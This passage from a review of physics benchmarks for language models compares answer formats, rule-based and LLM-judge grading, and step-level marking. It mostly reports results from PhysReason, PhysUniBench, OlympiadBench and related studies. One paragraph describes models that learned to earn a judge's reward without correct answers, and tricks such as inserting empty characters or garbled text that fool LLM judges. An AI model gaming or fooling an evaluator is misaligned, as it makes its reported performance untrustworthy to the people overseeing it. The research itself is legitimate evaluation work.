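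PhyX provides better evidence that weak models pick up clues from the options. Another version of the benchmark removes the description of the situation and leaves only the image and the question. InternVL3-14B solved only 5.1% of the open-ended questions in this version, but its multiple-choice score hardly changed, going from 47.5% to 45.9%. That score is well above chance, apparently without much help from the description.

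In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) studied where such gains come from. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, most of them not about physics, and varied when the models were given the options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they were given the options before reasoning than when they answered without any. Some models beat chance when given only the options and not the question, including Qwen3-32B, which did so by 13 points.

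A model can work out an answer and then pick the nearest option, but Raman and colleagues found this shortcut in only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. Replacing some of the options, including some correct ones, with "none of the above" made the list harder to exploit. Using more and harder distractors did not reliably do so, which suggests that PhysUniBench's plausible wrong answers alone may not stop a model from exploiting the options. Multiple-choice results remained a good guide to open-ended performance when a model received the options only after reasoning.

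The most careful comparison of the two formats on calculation problems comes from atmospheric science, which applies much of the same physics. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 670 four-option problems, both with the options and without them. Without options, models had to write a program that computes the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.5% with options and 60.0% without, or 61.9% counting any answer within 20% of the key as correct. Across six models, multiple-choice scores were still 20 to 39 points higher after a correction for guessing and with the 20% tolerance.

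Wrong answer keys accounted for some of this difference. Ran and colleagues found defects in 19 of the 67 templates used to generate the problems. Leaving these out raised scores by 6 to 18 points without options, but by only 2 to 6 points with them. When the key is wrong, a model can still pick the option marked correct if that option looks the most plausible. The remaining gap was 12 to 27 points. Having to write a program may explain part of it for the weaker models, but the stronger ones did about equally well with and without code on another set of problems.

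When a model's answer without options was far off, it often computed the same wrong value with options and then chose the nearest one. In the clearest cases, its output included a statement that the result was not among the options. Choosing the nearest option seems more common here than in the experiments of Raman and colleagues, perhaps because every answer here is a number.

Models also tend to score higher with answer options on other tasks. In *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, removing the options lowered accuracy in nearly every model family. Options sometimes hurt, though. In *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a benchmark on long audio recordings, 19% of model-question pairs were correct only with options, and 6% were correct only without them.

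Multiple-choice questions help some models much more than others, so subtracting the same amount from every score would not remove the advantage. To measure how much models gain by eliminating a question's own wrong options, *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) merges the options of several related questions into one long list. On QuALITY, a reading test, this lowered the strongest model's score by 3 points and the weakest's by 24. A strong model that knows most of the answers has little to gain from elimination, but on hard physics questions even strong models can gain a lot, as o4-mini's results on PhyX show.

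The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run on PhysUniBench. Its 1,247 multiple-choice questions already have reference answers, so researchers could remove the options and test GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 again. They would first have to set aside any questions that make no sense without options, like the one about the hydrogen atom.

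## Checking the final answer

To grade an open-ended answer, a grader has to find it in the response and then decide whether it means the same as the answer key. The grader can mark a correct answer wrong (a false rejection) or a wrong answer correct (a false acceptance). Programs with fixed rules mostly make false rejections. LLM judges handle unusual notation better, but they can accept wrong answers.

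### Rules and symbolic algebra

OlympiadBench uses fixed rules only. He and colleagues sorted the answers to most of its open-ended questions into five types, each with its own test:

| Type | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1/4 | The difference from the key is within a set tolerance |
| Expression | x = ½at² | The difference from the key simplifies to zero |
| Equation | x² + y² = 1 | With all terms on one side, one equation is a multiple of the other |
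| Tuple | (0, 0, 0) | Each element matches |
| Interval | (−∞, −1) ∪ (1, +∞) | Each endpoint matches |

The prompt tells the model which type of answer to give and how to format it. The program tidies up the response and the answer key, then compares them as text. It runs the mathematical tests only if the texts differ.

The tension in the two-ball problem shows how the test for expressions works. The key is mg + mv²/L, and a model might answer m(g + v²/L). SymPy subtracts one from the other, expands the brackets and gets zero, so the answer counts as correct. An answer of mg − mv²/L would leave a difference of 2mv²/L and count as wrong.

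This test can fail when two expressions are equal only under a condition that the program hasn't been given. OlympiadBench gives the example of a√b and √(a²b), which are equal when a isn't negative. If a is −2 and b is 9, the first is −6 and the second is 6. A mass or a length can't be negative, but SymPy allows for negative values unless someone rules them out.

The same problem arises when a model uses different symbols from the key. In the olympiad problem about the charged ring, the key for the focal length is f = mv²/(2e|q|βd), where β = 1/(16πε₀R³). A model could substitute for β and correctly answer f = 8πε₀R³mv²/(e|q|d). The difference between the two expressions doesn't simplify to zero, because the program doesn't have the formula for β. OlympiadBench acknowledges that its grader compares only the two expressions and ignores any constraints in the question.

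Ansari and colleagues found a similar case in PRISM-Physics, another benchmark with a rule-based grader. The grader gave no credit to a response that differed from the key only in notation. The question concerns a diver slowed by water, and the key for one part is m d²x/dt² = −b(dx/dt)². The model wrote m dV/dt = −bV², which is the same equation because V is dx/dt. Its other answers had only minor differences, such as x(t) instead of x.

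This kind of grader can't check proofs, because they have no final expression to compare. OlympiadBench has 1,748 proof questions, all but 44 in mathematics, and its published scores exclude them. A computer can check a proof if someone first translates it into a formal language, but He and colleagues note that this takes expert knowledge. They instead checked a sample by hand and found that GPT-4V had solved 6 of 81 proof questions from Chinese mathematics competitions.

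Rule-based checking can also accept an answer that a model reached by faulty reasoning. OlympiadBench reports this mainly for questions with simple answers, such as zero. No method that checks only the final answer can detect the faulty reasoning, which is one reason to mark the steps as well.

### Rounding, units and signs

By default, OlympiadBench accepts a number if it is within 10⁻⁸ of the key. This works for a mathematics problem with the answer 1/4, but physics answers often depend on rounding. If the ball in the two-ball problem hits at 2 m/s, its starting height v²/2g is 0.204 m with g = 9.8 m/s² and 0.200 m with g = 10 m/s². Both values of g are common in school physics.

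OlympiadBench therefore allows a larger error on physics problems. It uses the official margin if there is one and otherwise a margin chosen by hand. In one case the margin was too narrow. GPT-4V had rounded √2 to 1.414 during the calculation, and the grader rejected its answer even though the method was right.

OlympiadBench decided against a relative tolerance, such as 1% of the correct answer, because it would allow large errors on large answers. But a fixed margin is worse for small answers. The magnitude of an electron's charge is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, so with the default margin of 10⁻⁸, an answer of zero would count as correct. A relative tolerance avoids this and is closer to how physicists quote results, to a certain number of significant figures. It fails only when the correct answer is zero.

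A program that compares numbers without converting units can reject a correct answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of 3 hours and 180 minutes, and of 0.5π and 90° for an angle. Stating the required unit in the question can avoid the problem. Otherwise, the grader needs a conversion table or a language model that can convert units.

Signs are harder to check because a minus sign can be either a mistake or a convention. Ansari and colleagues describe a question from Humanity's Last Exam about the force that pulls the two ends of a polymer chain together. The key gives the size of the force, 3E(0)x/(nℓ)², where x is the distance between the ends, E(0) is the kinetic energy when x is zero, n is the number of mass points and ℓ is the distance between neighbouring ones. GPT-5.6-Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, gave the same formula with a minus sign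 to show that the force is attractive, along with a longer version that is valid for larger x. The LLM judge marked the response wrong. Ignoring minus signs would have fixed this case, but it would also have accepted mg − mv²/L for the string tension, which is a real error.

### How many correct answers the rules reject

Huang and colleagues measured how often such rules fail. They collected 8,000 responses to questions from four mathematics datasets and had GPT-4o label each one as correct or incorrect. On a sample of 1,000, its labels agreed closely with human judgments. They then ran three widely used rule-based graders on responses from one of the stronger models and calculated two figures:

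- **Precision** is the share of accepted answers that are correct. It was above 99% for all three graders.
- **Recall** is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts. It averaged 86%, and fell to 78% on the hardest dataset.

When precision is this high, a model's measured score is roughly its true accuracy multiplied by the recall. With a recall of 86%, a model that solves 90% of the questions would score about 77%, and a perfect model would score 86%.

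Recall was lower for stronger models, partly because they solve harder questions whose answers are more complicated. A rule-based grader can therefore make the gap between a strong model and a weak one look smaller than it is. Recall also fell outside mathematics. On general science questions, which are closer to those in a physics benchmark, one grader recognised only 47% of the correct answers.

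Many false rejections have trivial causes. *TinyV* (2025), a study of such errors in mathematics, lists cases where the only difference is a space, as in 2 x and 2x, or a plus sign before the infinity symbol. In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), the model gives the four correct pairs of numbers but puts each pair in its own box, and the strictest grader rejects the answer.

Some rule-based graders are less precise than the three that Huang and colleagues tested. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes two that accepted wrong answers and rejected correct ones more often than the alternatives. It also warns that a program can change the meaning of the answer key while converting it into a comparable form, so a model's answer could match the key exactly and still be marked wrong.

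### Partial credit for similar formulas

The graders described so far treat a small slip the same as a completely wrong answer. *PHYBench* gives partial credit, using a measure called expression edit distance (EED). The answer to each of its questions is a single formula. The grader accepts any equivalent form, but rejects decimal approximations and equations that still need solving.

SymPy first converts the key and the response into a standard form and represents each one as a tree. The symbols and numbers are the leaves, and operations such as addition and multiplication are the branching points. The program then counts the fewest nodes it has to insert, delete or replace to turn the key's tree into the response's tree, with a discount for adding or removing a large branch. Dividing this count by the number of nodes in the key's tree gives the relative distance r, which determines the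 score:

- If r = 0, the score is 100.
- If r is between 0 and 0.6, the score is 60 − 100r.
- If r is larger, the score is 0.

In SymPy's usual representation, the tension mg + mv²/L has 12 nodes. The wrong answer mg − mv²/L has one extra node, a factor of −1, so r is 1/12 and the score is about 52. The answer mv²/L, which leaves out the ball's weight, has four fewer nodes, so r is 4/12 and the score is about 27.

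The score therefore measures how closely a formula resembles the answer key rather than how good the physics is. The answer with the wrong sign gets more than half marks, even though it implies that the string goes slack as the ball swings faster. But a model that makes a small slip early in a long derivation can end up with a very different formula and score nothing.

The main advantage of partial credit is that it separates models that would otherwise all get zero on a question, so a benchmark needs fewer questions to tell them apart. PHYBench estimates that 500 questions scored with EED distinguish models about as well as 1,500 questions marked right or wrong. The two methods rank the models almost identically, but the EED scores are higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gets 36.9% of the questions right and has an average EED score of 49.5.

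EED still depends on SymPy reading the formula correctly. One PHYBench question has three identical balls on a smooth surface with a rope tied around them and a fourth ball resting on top. Each ball has weight P, and the question asks for the tension in the rope. The key is √6P/18, and GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6). Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives

P/(3√6) = √6P/(3 × 6) = √6P/18

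so the two are equal. Ansari and colleagues report that the answer nevertheless got an EED score of zero.

They don't explain why, but the algebra is unlikely to be the cause. SymPy automatically rewrites 1/√6 as √6/6, so both answers should have produced the same tree. The error probably happened earlier, when the program extracted the answer or converted it from LaTeX. A score of zero can therefore mean that the program failed to read the answer, even under a scoring method that gives partial credit.

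### Language models as judges

The LLM judge that Zhang and colleagues use for PhysReason works in two stages. It first extracts the model's answer to each sub-question from the response, and then compares each answer with the key. The score for the whole problem is

score = Σ |sᵢ| C(âᵢ, aᵢ) / Σ |sᵢ|

Here aᵢ is the correct answer to sub-question i, and âᵢ is the model's answer. C is 1 if the two agree and 0 if they don't, and |sᵢ| is the number of steps in the worked solution. In the two-ball problem, a response that gets only the energy loss wrong scores (1 + 1 + 0)/(1 + 1 + 2) = 2/4, or 50%.

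The weights matter more in longer problems. One of PhysReason's hard problems involves a slider and a ball on a track, and its three parts take one, eight and five steps. A model that gets only the second part wrong scores 6/14, or 43%, whereas equal weights would give it 67%. Three of the eight steps in that part only combine the results of earlier steps. Someone else might have written the same solution in five steps, and the model would then have scored 6/11, or 55%, for the same answers.

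To test the judge, Zhang and colleagues collected 8,400 responses from seven models and checked a random sample of 1,000 by hand. They compared their two-stage method with simply giving a language model the response and the key and asking whether the answers were correct:

| Judge | Direct judging | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 87.81% | 98.96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.78% | 99.35% |
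| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking | 91.24% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.31% | not tested |

The two-stage method cuts DeepSeek-V3's error rate from about 10% to less than 1%. It also makes DeepSeek-V3 a more accurate judge than DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, is when judging directly. This is probably because the judge no longer has to find the answer in pages of working, which may contain abandoned attempts, while also deciding whether it is right. So few judging errors should have little effect on the overall scores.

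The test has some gaps, however. Co-authors of the paper checked the responses, and the results don't show whether the remaining errors were false acceptances or false rejections. Zhang and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V3 as the judge for the whole benchmark, which is also one of the models they rank. DeepSeek-V3 was not among the seven models in the test, so the test can't show whether it judges its own answers more leniently.

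Other studies show that LLM judges can be too lenient. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, OpenAI's o3 recognised correct answers that the rule-based graders had missed, but it also gave credit for an incomplete set of solutions. A judge that made the same error in physics might accept one launch angle when the question asks for both.

Models can also learn to fool a judge. Huang and colleagues used several judges to reward a model during training, and in some runs the model learned to produce text that earned the reward without a correct answer. They then found that simple tricks, such as adding empty characters or garbled text to an answer, often fooled judges that write out their reasoning, while judges trained to give only a verdict were more robust. A benchmark score is therefore less trustworthy if the developer trained the model with a similar judge.

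### Rules first, then a judge

Rules and language models have different weaknesses as checkers, so it makes sense to combine them. Huang and colleagues checked answers with rules first and sent only the rejected ones to a language model. This raised recall by about three percentage points and kept precision above 98%.

The choice of language model makes a large difference. Among the answers that the rules had rejected, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters found only about half of the correct ones. The best model trained specifically for grading found 86%, and 90% of the answers it accepted were correct. In their review of the field, Ansari and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yosef and colleagues that found errors in how symbolic graders handle units and represent numbers. They describe trained graders such as SCI-Verifier (2025) as better at recognising equivalent answers, though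 still fallible. In their own audit, they found that grader errors were most common on the two benchmarks that rely on rules alone.

PhysUniBench also combines the two methods. Wang and colleagues first check whether the boxed answer matches the key exactly. If it doesn't, SymPy tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. GPT-4o judges the answers that SymPy can't settle and those that contain words, and a person may look at ambiguous cases.

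To find out how much the choice of judge matters, Wang and colleagues graded GPT-5.2's answers to the open-ended questions twice, once with GPT-4o and once with Qwen2.5-VL-72B. These are the shares that each judge accepted at the five difficulty levels:

| Level | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 79.9% | 90.0% | 10.1 |
| 2 | 65.2% | 73.2% | 8.0 |
| 3 | 56.5% | 64.7% | 8.2 |
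| 4 | 47.2% | 52.8% | 5.6 |
| 5 (hardest) | 41.1% | 46.7% | 5.6 |
| Overall | 58.0% | 65.5% | 7.5 |

The overall gap equals about 154 of the 2,057 questions, but the judges may have disagreed on more, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out.

The totals don't show which judge is more accurate, but the pattern across the levels suggests that GPT-4o may be rejecting correct answers. If Qwen were accepting a fixed share of the wrong answers, the gap between the judges should be widest at Level 5, which has the most wrong answers. Instead, it is widest at Level 1, and at every level Qwen accepts 12% to 15% more answers than GPT-4o, as expected if GPT-4o were rejecting about one correct answer in nine. The levels may also differ in the kinds of answer they require, so confirming this would mean checking the disputed answers by hand.

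Wang and colleagues report a comparison of the two judges for only one model. Both judges accept fewer of its answers as the questions get harder. Wang and colleagues also say that the judges rank the models consistently, and conclude that their results don't depend on a single judge, but a comparison on one model can't support a claim about rankings.

The main danger for rankings is comparing scores from different judges. GPT-5 scores 51.6% on the open-ended questions with GPT-4o as the judge. If Qwen's grading of GPT-5 were more lenient by the same proportion, the score would be about 58%, the same as GPT-5.2's score with GPT-4o as the judge in this comparison. The choice of judge could therefore hide the whole difference between the two models. Scores may also vary when the same judge grades again. The main results table lists GPT-5.2 at 59.7%, also with GPT-4o as the judge, and Wang and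 colleagues don't explain the 1.7-point difference.

Using one judge for every model is safer, but the ranking is reliable only if the judge is equally strict with all of them. Suppose two models each solve 45% of the questions, and the judge marks wrong 5% of one model's correct answers and 12% of the other's, perhaps because the second model writes its formulas in a less common form. Their scores would differ by about three points, almost as much as the gap between Gemini-2.5-Pro (42.7%) and o4-mini (39.3%). GPT-5.2's lead of 8.1 points over GPT-5 is harder to explain this way. Wang and colleagues could test the rest of the ranking by having Qwen grade the other models' answers too.

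## Marking the steps of a solution

A score based only on the final answer doesn't show whether a model slipped in the last line or completely misunderstood the problem. All three benchmarks include worked solutions that could help show this, but OlympiadBench and PhysUniBench score only the final answers. PhysReason also marks the steps against its worked solutions, each of which Zhang and colleagues first had to turn into a marking scheme.

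### PhysReason's marking scheme

The scheme lists four things for each step: the theorem, the target (the quantity that the step finds), the formula and the value. In the two-ball problem, the third step finds the speed of the balls after they stick together:

- Theorem: conservation of momentum
- Target: velocity of A and B after the collision
- Formula: mv = 2mv′
- Value: v/2

An LLM judge marks a response in four stages:

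1. For each gold step, it searches the response for the passage that finds the same target. The response can therefore number its steps differently or contain abandoned attempts.
2. It gives half a mark for the right formula and half for the right value. The step-level score is the average over all the gold steps.
3. If any gold step has lost marks, it finds the corresponding passages in the response and records the earliest one as the first error.
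4. It assigns the first error to one of seven types and writes a short explanation.

Suppose a model solves the two-ball problem correctly until the last line, where it writes the right formula for the energy loss but makes a subtraction error. Its step-level score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4, or 87.5%, while its answer-level score is 50%.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the last two stages with a problem about a car that brakes for a line of children at a crossing. The car takes 4 s to stop, the road is 6 m wide, the line is 6 m long, and the children walk at 0.5 m/s. The task is to find how long the car must wait for all of them to cross. The model divides the width of the road by the walking speed and gets 12 s. But the last child starts 6 m behind the first and has to walk 12 m, which takes 24 s. The judge identifies the first error as the step where the model leaves out the length of the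 line, and treats the wrong final answer as a consequence.

The response seems to contain a second mistake. If the children set off when the car starts to brake, the car is still moving for the first 4 s and waits for only 20 s. The model calculates the braking time but never subtracts it, and the published analysis doesn't mention this. Recording only the first error avoids counting one mistake several times, but it can hide later mistakes with a different cause.

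### How reliably the judge finds the first error

Zhang and colleagues tested the judge on the same 1,000 responses they had used to test answer checking. They marked the first error in each faulty response by hand and compared two methods. In direct judging, a language model received the response and the gold solution and was asked to identify the first wrong step. The four models tested this way were correct in only 33% to 38% of cases. With the staged method, Gemini-2.0-Flash identified the right step in 97.2% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 98.0%, compared with 34.5% for DeepSeek-V3 in direct judging.

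The gap is much wider than for final answers, where direct judging was already about 90% accurate. A judge looking for the first error directly has to match up two long derivations that may be divided into different steps. The staged method instead makes a series of small comparisons, each about one quantity.

The test measures whether the judge finds the right step, but not whether it gives the right marks or chooses the right error type. It uses only responses that contain an error, so it can't show how often the judge reports an error in a correct solution.

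### A correct solution that loses marks

In the two-ball problem, a solver can get the energy loss directly from the reduced mass, without finding the speed of the balls after the collision. A strict marker would give full marks for the first two steps, nothing for the missing speed, and half a mark for the last step, where the value is right but the formula differs from the gold solution:

(1 + 1 + 0 + 0.5)/4 = 0.625

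This fully correct solution scores 62.5%, less than the 87.5% for the response with the wrong energy loss. The judge would then also look for the solution's first error, even though it has none.

Longer problems offer more shortcuts. In PhysReason's hard example, a slider hits a ball of equal mass in an elastic collision. The gold solution has one step for conservation of momentum, one for conservation of energy, and a third for the result that the slider stops and the ball takes over its velocity. A solver who knows this result can skip the first two steps. If the marker gives no credit for skipped steps, a fully correct solution scores 12 out of 14, or 86%.

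An LLM judge may be more generous than this. The published averages don't show whether it is, because partial credit for wrong answers also raises step-level scores. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scores 73.3% at the step level and 56.8% at the answer level. If some models take more shortcuts than others, strict marking could also affect the ranking.

### Marking schemes that allow other methods

One remedy is to mark the steps the model actually wrote. *PhysElite* (Xu, Gao et al., 2026), a benchmark of 11,586 olympiad-level problems, uses an LLM judge to divide each response into its key steps. The judge gives each step 1 if correct, 0.5 if it has the right idea but a local slip, and 0 if wrong. The reduced-mass solution would get full marks. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro) mark every response independently, and their scores are averaged.

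Without a fixed list of steps, however, the score depends on how the judge divides the response. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 has to find the thickness of a transparent film from the peaks in its transmission spectrum. It derives the right formula but misreads the spacing of the peaks, and answers 11.5 μm when the film is about 50 μm thick. The judge divides the response into five steps and scores them 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0.5, an average of 0.70. Two of the correct steps are the formula for the peak frequencies and the formula for their spacing, which follows immediately from the first. If the judge had counted these as one step, the score would have been 0.625.

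The judge must also decide how to mark a step that correctly uses an earlier wrong result. In the film problem, GPT-5.2 gave half a mark for putting the wrong spacing into the right formula. In a gas-cycle problem, another model wrote 27/4 instead of 21/4 in an expression for the heat absorbed. It then integrated this expression correctly, but GPT-5.2 gave the integration no marks.

To validate the scores, Xu and colleagues had experts mark 800 responses, 400 of them twice. The two experts agreed at a rate of 0.95, while pairs of LLM judges agreed at rates of 0.81 to 0.87. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges' average score differed from the human score by 0.06 in mechanics and 0.13 in optics. Some disagreements are about how much a solver has to explain. In one entropy calculation, GPT-5.2 deducted half a mark because the response didn't describe a reversible path, while the expert accepted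 the standard formula without one. Claude Opus 4.6 also marks its own responses and has the highest step-level score of the 18 models, even though Grok-4.2 gets more final answers right.

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM-Physics*, keep the gold solution but record which formulas depend on which. They store it as a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows run from each formula to the formulas derived from it and never form a loop. A response earns credit for every formula it contains and for all the formulas that lead to it. If M is the set of formulas found in the response, Anc(M) the set of formulas that lead to them, and N the number of formulas in the graph, then

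score = |M ∪ Anc(M)| / N

A simple graph for the two-ball problem has four formulas, one for each result, and one arrow from v′ = v/2 to ΔE = ¼mv². The reduced-mass solution contains H, F and ΔE, and credit for ΔE passes back to v′, so the solution gets 4/4. A response that contains only ΔE gets 2/4. A rule that credited every step before the last match would also give it credit for the height and tension, which it doesn't contain.

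Zhao and colleagues prove that theirs is the only rule that credits every matched formula, passes credit back to all its prerequisites and credits nothing else. They don't prove that these are the right conditions for fair marking. Passing credit back is justified only if a solver who writes a formula has also worked out what leads to it, but a model that has memorised ¼mv² gets credit for a momentum calculation it never did. The graph also helps with an alternative solution only if that solution reaches a formula in the gold solution. If the reduced-mass solver makes a mistake in the last line, nothing matches ΔE, and the solver loses the credit for v′ too.

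A program decides whether two formulas match, without an LLM judge. It first replaces constants and units with standard forms. It then picks one variable, gives random values to the others, solves both equations for the chosen variable and compares the results. After several rounds, it would accept F − mg = mv²/L and F = m(g + v²/L) as the same equation. The program can still fail on notation, as it did with the diver whose velocity appears as V in the response and dx/dt in the key. Zhao and colleagues report that their scores are closer to human experts' scores than those from PhysReason's method or a plain LLM judge. They also criticise PhysReason for comparing only expressions and not equations, but this criticism seems mistaken because PhysReason's marking schemes contain equations such as mv = 2mv′.

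Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *HiPhO*, use official marking schemes, which olympiad organisers write for human contestants. Their benchmark consists of 13 exam papers from 2024 and 2025, seven of which have such a scheme. Gemini-2.5-Flash awards the marks, and the score for each problem is

problem score = max(answer-level score, step-level score)

A correct answer therefore gets full marks whatever the method, and the steps affect the score only when the answer is wrong. If the organisers publish several solutions, as the Nordic-Baltic olympiad does, the grader applies each scheme and keeps the highest score. Official schemes also reflect the organisers' judgment of what each step is worth, whereas PhysReason gives a routine rearrangement as much weight as the key idea. The drawbacks are that most textbook and practice problems have no official scheme, and that faulty reasoning gets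 full marks if it happens to reach the correct answer.

PhysReason could easily adopt the same rule, because Zhang and colleagues already calculate both scores. Taking the higher score for each problem would raise the reduced-mass solution's mark from 62.5% to 100%.

The table applies the other three methods to the two-ball problem. It assumes that the PhysReason marker is strict, that PRISM-Physics uses the four-formula graph, and that the PhysElite judge counts each result as one step and gives half a mark for a step with a slip.

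| Response | Zhang and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced mass, all correct | 62.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Gold method, slip in the last line | 87.5% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Reduced mass, slip in the last line | 50% | 50% | 83% |

Only PhysElite's method treats the two slips about equally.

### Why scores fall on longer problems

Zhang and colleagues found that every model they tested does worse on PhysReason's longer problems, and they conclude that models can't stay accurate over many consecutive steps. But scores would also fall if a model were equally accurate at every step, because a longer solution has more steps where it could make a mistake.

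If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps without an error with probability

s = pⁿ

so p is the n-th root of s. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average score in the original tests. Its answer-level scores give these values:

| Class | Average steps (n) | Score (s) | Implied reliability per step (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 3.3 | 75.11% | 91.7% |
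| Easy | 5.0 | 65.08% | 91.8% |
| Medium | 8.4 | 54.84% | 93.1% |
| Hard | 15.6 | 31.95% | 92.9% |

The score falls by more than half, but the implied reliability per step stays at about 92–93%. On these figures, DeepSeek-R1 is no worse at a typical step of a hard problem than of an easy one.

The step-level scores provide a rough check. If a response earns nothing after its first error, its expected step-level score is (p + p² + … + pⁿ)/n, where p is the chance of getting each step right and n is the number of steps. With p = 93%, the formula gives 85.7%, 80.9%, 72.2% and 57.7% for the four classes. DeepSeek-R1 scores 85.9%, 79.8%, 72.0% and 51.5%. The formula is close for all but the hard problems, where it overestimates the score.

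Small differences in per-step reliability have large effects on long problems. GPT-4o's score of 11.03% on the hard class implies that it gets each step right 87% of the time. That is only six points below the rate for DeepSeek-R1, whose score is almost three times as high. Halving the error rate per step from 7% to 3.5% would raise the score on a 15.6-step problem from 32% to 57%.

The 92–93% is an estimate that treats each problem as all or nothing, whereas the real score gives partial credit for each correct sub-question. Zhang and colleagues print one full example from each class. If these are typical, and a model gets each sub-question right or wrong independently of the others, DeepSeek-R1's scores imply reliabilities of 85%, 75%, 84% and 83%. The estimate depends heavily on how one treats the sub-questions, but neither version shows a steady decline as problems get longer.

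Results from PhysElite are also consistent with a constant error rate. Claude Opus 4.6 makes its first error at step 2.48 on average. It completes only about 17% of the problems without an error, judging from a comparison Xu and colleagues make with Grok-4.2. If it were equally likely to fail at every step, that completion rate would put the average first error at step 2.3 in a five-step solution and step 2.7 in a six-step one, the lengths of the detailed examples in the paper. The early average therefore need not mean that the model mostly struggles with the start of a problem.

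The assumption that errors are independent is harder to defend. A model may get every later step wrong after misreading a diagram, but it can also go back and correct mistakes it notices.

### What kinds of errors models make

Step marking also makes it possible to ask why a solution failed. Zhang and colleagues sort first errors into seven types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Diagram analysis | Misreading the units on the axis of a graph |
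| Theorem application | Using conservation of energy where friction does a lot of work |
| Condition analysis | Leaving out friction where it matters |
| Process understanding | Believing that constant velocity requires a constant force |
| Variable relationship | Assuming that acceleration is proportional to velocity |
| Calculation | Mixing up metres and centimetres |
| Boundary conditions | Ignoring air resistance at high speed |

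The error types overlap. A model that forgets about friction and then uses conservation of energy has made both a condition error and a theorem error. The official examples for both theorem application and boundary conditions include using a formula outside its valid range. In the two-ball problem, someone who assumes that the collision conserves mechanical energy might have misapplied a theorem or misunderstood the process. An LLM assigns the error type, but the 97–98% accuracy applies only to locating the error.

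Studies of the other benchmarks use different categories and reach very different conclusions:

| Study | Model | Errors examined | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Several | First errors on PhysReason-mini | Theorem application, process understanding, calculation and condition analysis are the most common |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 212 wrong answers to open-ended mechanics questions | 61.8% calculation, 17.9% logic, 16.0% understanding the problem, 12.7% missing knowledge |
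| He and colleagues | GPT-4V | 67 failed olympiad physics problems | Confused concepts and unnecessary variables; almost no numerical errors |
| Xu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 wrong answers to olympiad-level problems | 31% physical perception, 25% misapplied laws, 18% algebra, 13% incomplete, 8% geometry or vision, 6% numerical |

"Physical perception" in the last row means misreading the situation, for example its variables, constraints or stated conditions.

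Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a calculation error. Wang and colleagues include mistakes in algebra as well as arithmetic. For Claude Opus 4.6, the comparable share, combining algebra and numerical errors, is 24%. That is still far below 61.8%, so definitions explain only some of the gap.

The counting rules differ too. Wang and colleagues allow two labels for the same answer, so their percentages add up to 108.4%. If a model misunderstands a problem and later makes an arithmetic mistake, they count both errors, while Zhang and colleagues would count only the first, the misunderstanding. Counting only first errors tends to raise the share of mistakes in setting up a problem, because most of the calculation comes later.

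The choice of problems probably matters more. Qwen2.5-VL-72B solved each of PhysUniBench's open-ended questions at least once, so a model of similar ability, such as GPT-4o, can probably set most of them up at least occasionally. This would make calculation errors look more common than they are in undergraduate mechanics as a whole. Olympiad problems, by contrast, often ask for a formula, which leaves little arithmetic to get wrong. Of PhysElite's 11,586 answers, 1,449 are numerical and 7,767 are symbolic expressions.

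On PhysReason-mini, OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini-high make fewer calculation errors than the other models but more errors in understanding the physical process. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be a trade-off. Another possible explanation is that when a model makes fewer arithmetic mistakes, its other mistakes become a larger share of the total, even if it makes no more of them.

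The error labels are also uncertain. Xu and colleagues illustrate algebraic errors with a response that takes a radius of 18.0 cm as 18.0 m. By their own definitions, this is a numerical mistake, which includes unit conversion errors. Their example of a perception error is a response that confuses the total energy of black-body radiation, which grows as T⁴, with the peak of its spectrum, which grows as T⁵. This could equally count as applying the wrong law. Their six percentages also sum to 101, although they sampled 100 errors.

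An experiment with a calculation tool gives some evidence that doesn't depend on labels. Xu and colleagues gave two models access to Python, including SymPy, on a sample of 400 problems that included extra ones with numerical and equation answers. Claude Opus 4.6 used Python on 98% of the problems, and its accuracy rose by 15 percentage points. GPT-4o used it on 44% and gained only 3.5 points.

Claude Opus 4.6 gains more than one might expect from the label "6% numerical", but the gain fits the broader total of 24%. The model gets about 72% of all PhysElite answers wrong, and 24% of those would be about 17 points. GPT-4o's small gain is harder to reconcile with the finding that 61.8% of its errors involve calculation, since Wang and colleagues suggest that programs and other tools could help with such errors. On olympiad problems, GPT-4o may fail before it has a useful equation to give Python,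 so the result doesn't rule out a larger benefit on undergraduate mechanics.

### Giving the model a second attempt

If a judge can find the first error, it can also tell the model about it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the 200 problems of PhysReason-mini. In a plain retry, the model received the question and its own previous solution. In a guided retry, it also received the location and an explanation of its first error. The table shows each model's first answer-level score and how many points it gained or lost on each kind of retry:

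| Model | First attempt | Change after plain retry | Change after guided retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.6% | −4.3 | +1.7 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking | 54.4% | −3.8 | +2.4 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 46.5% | −3.8 | +5.0 |
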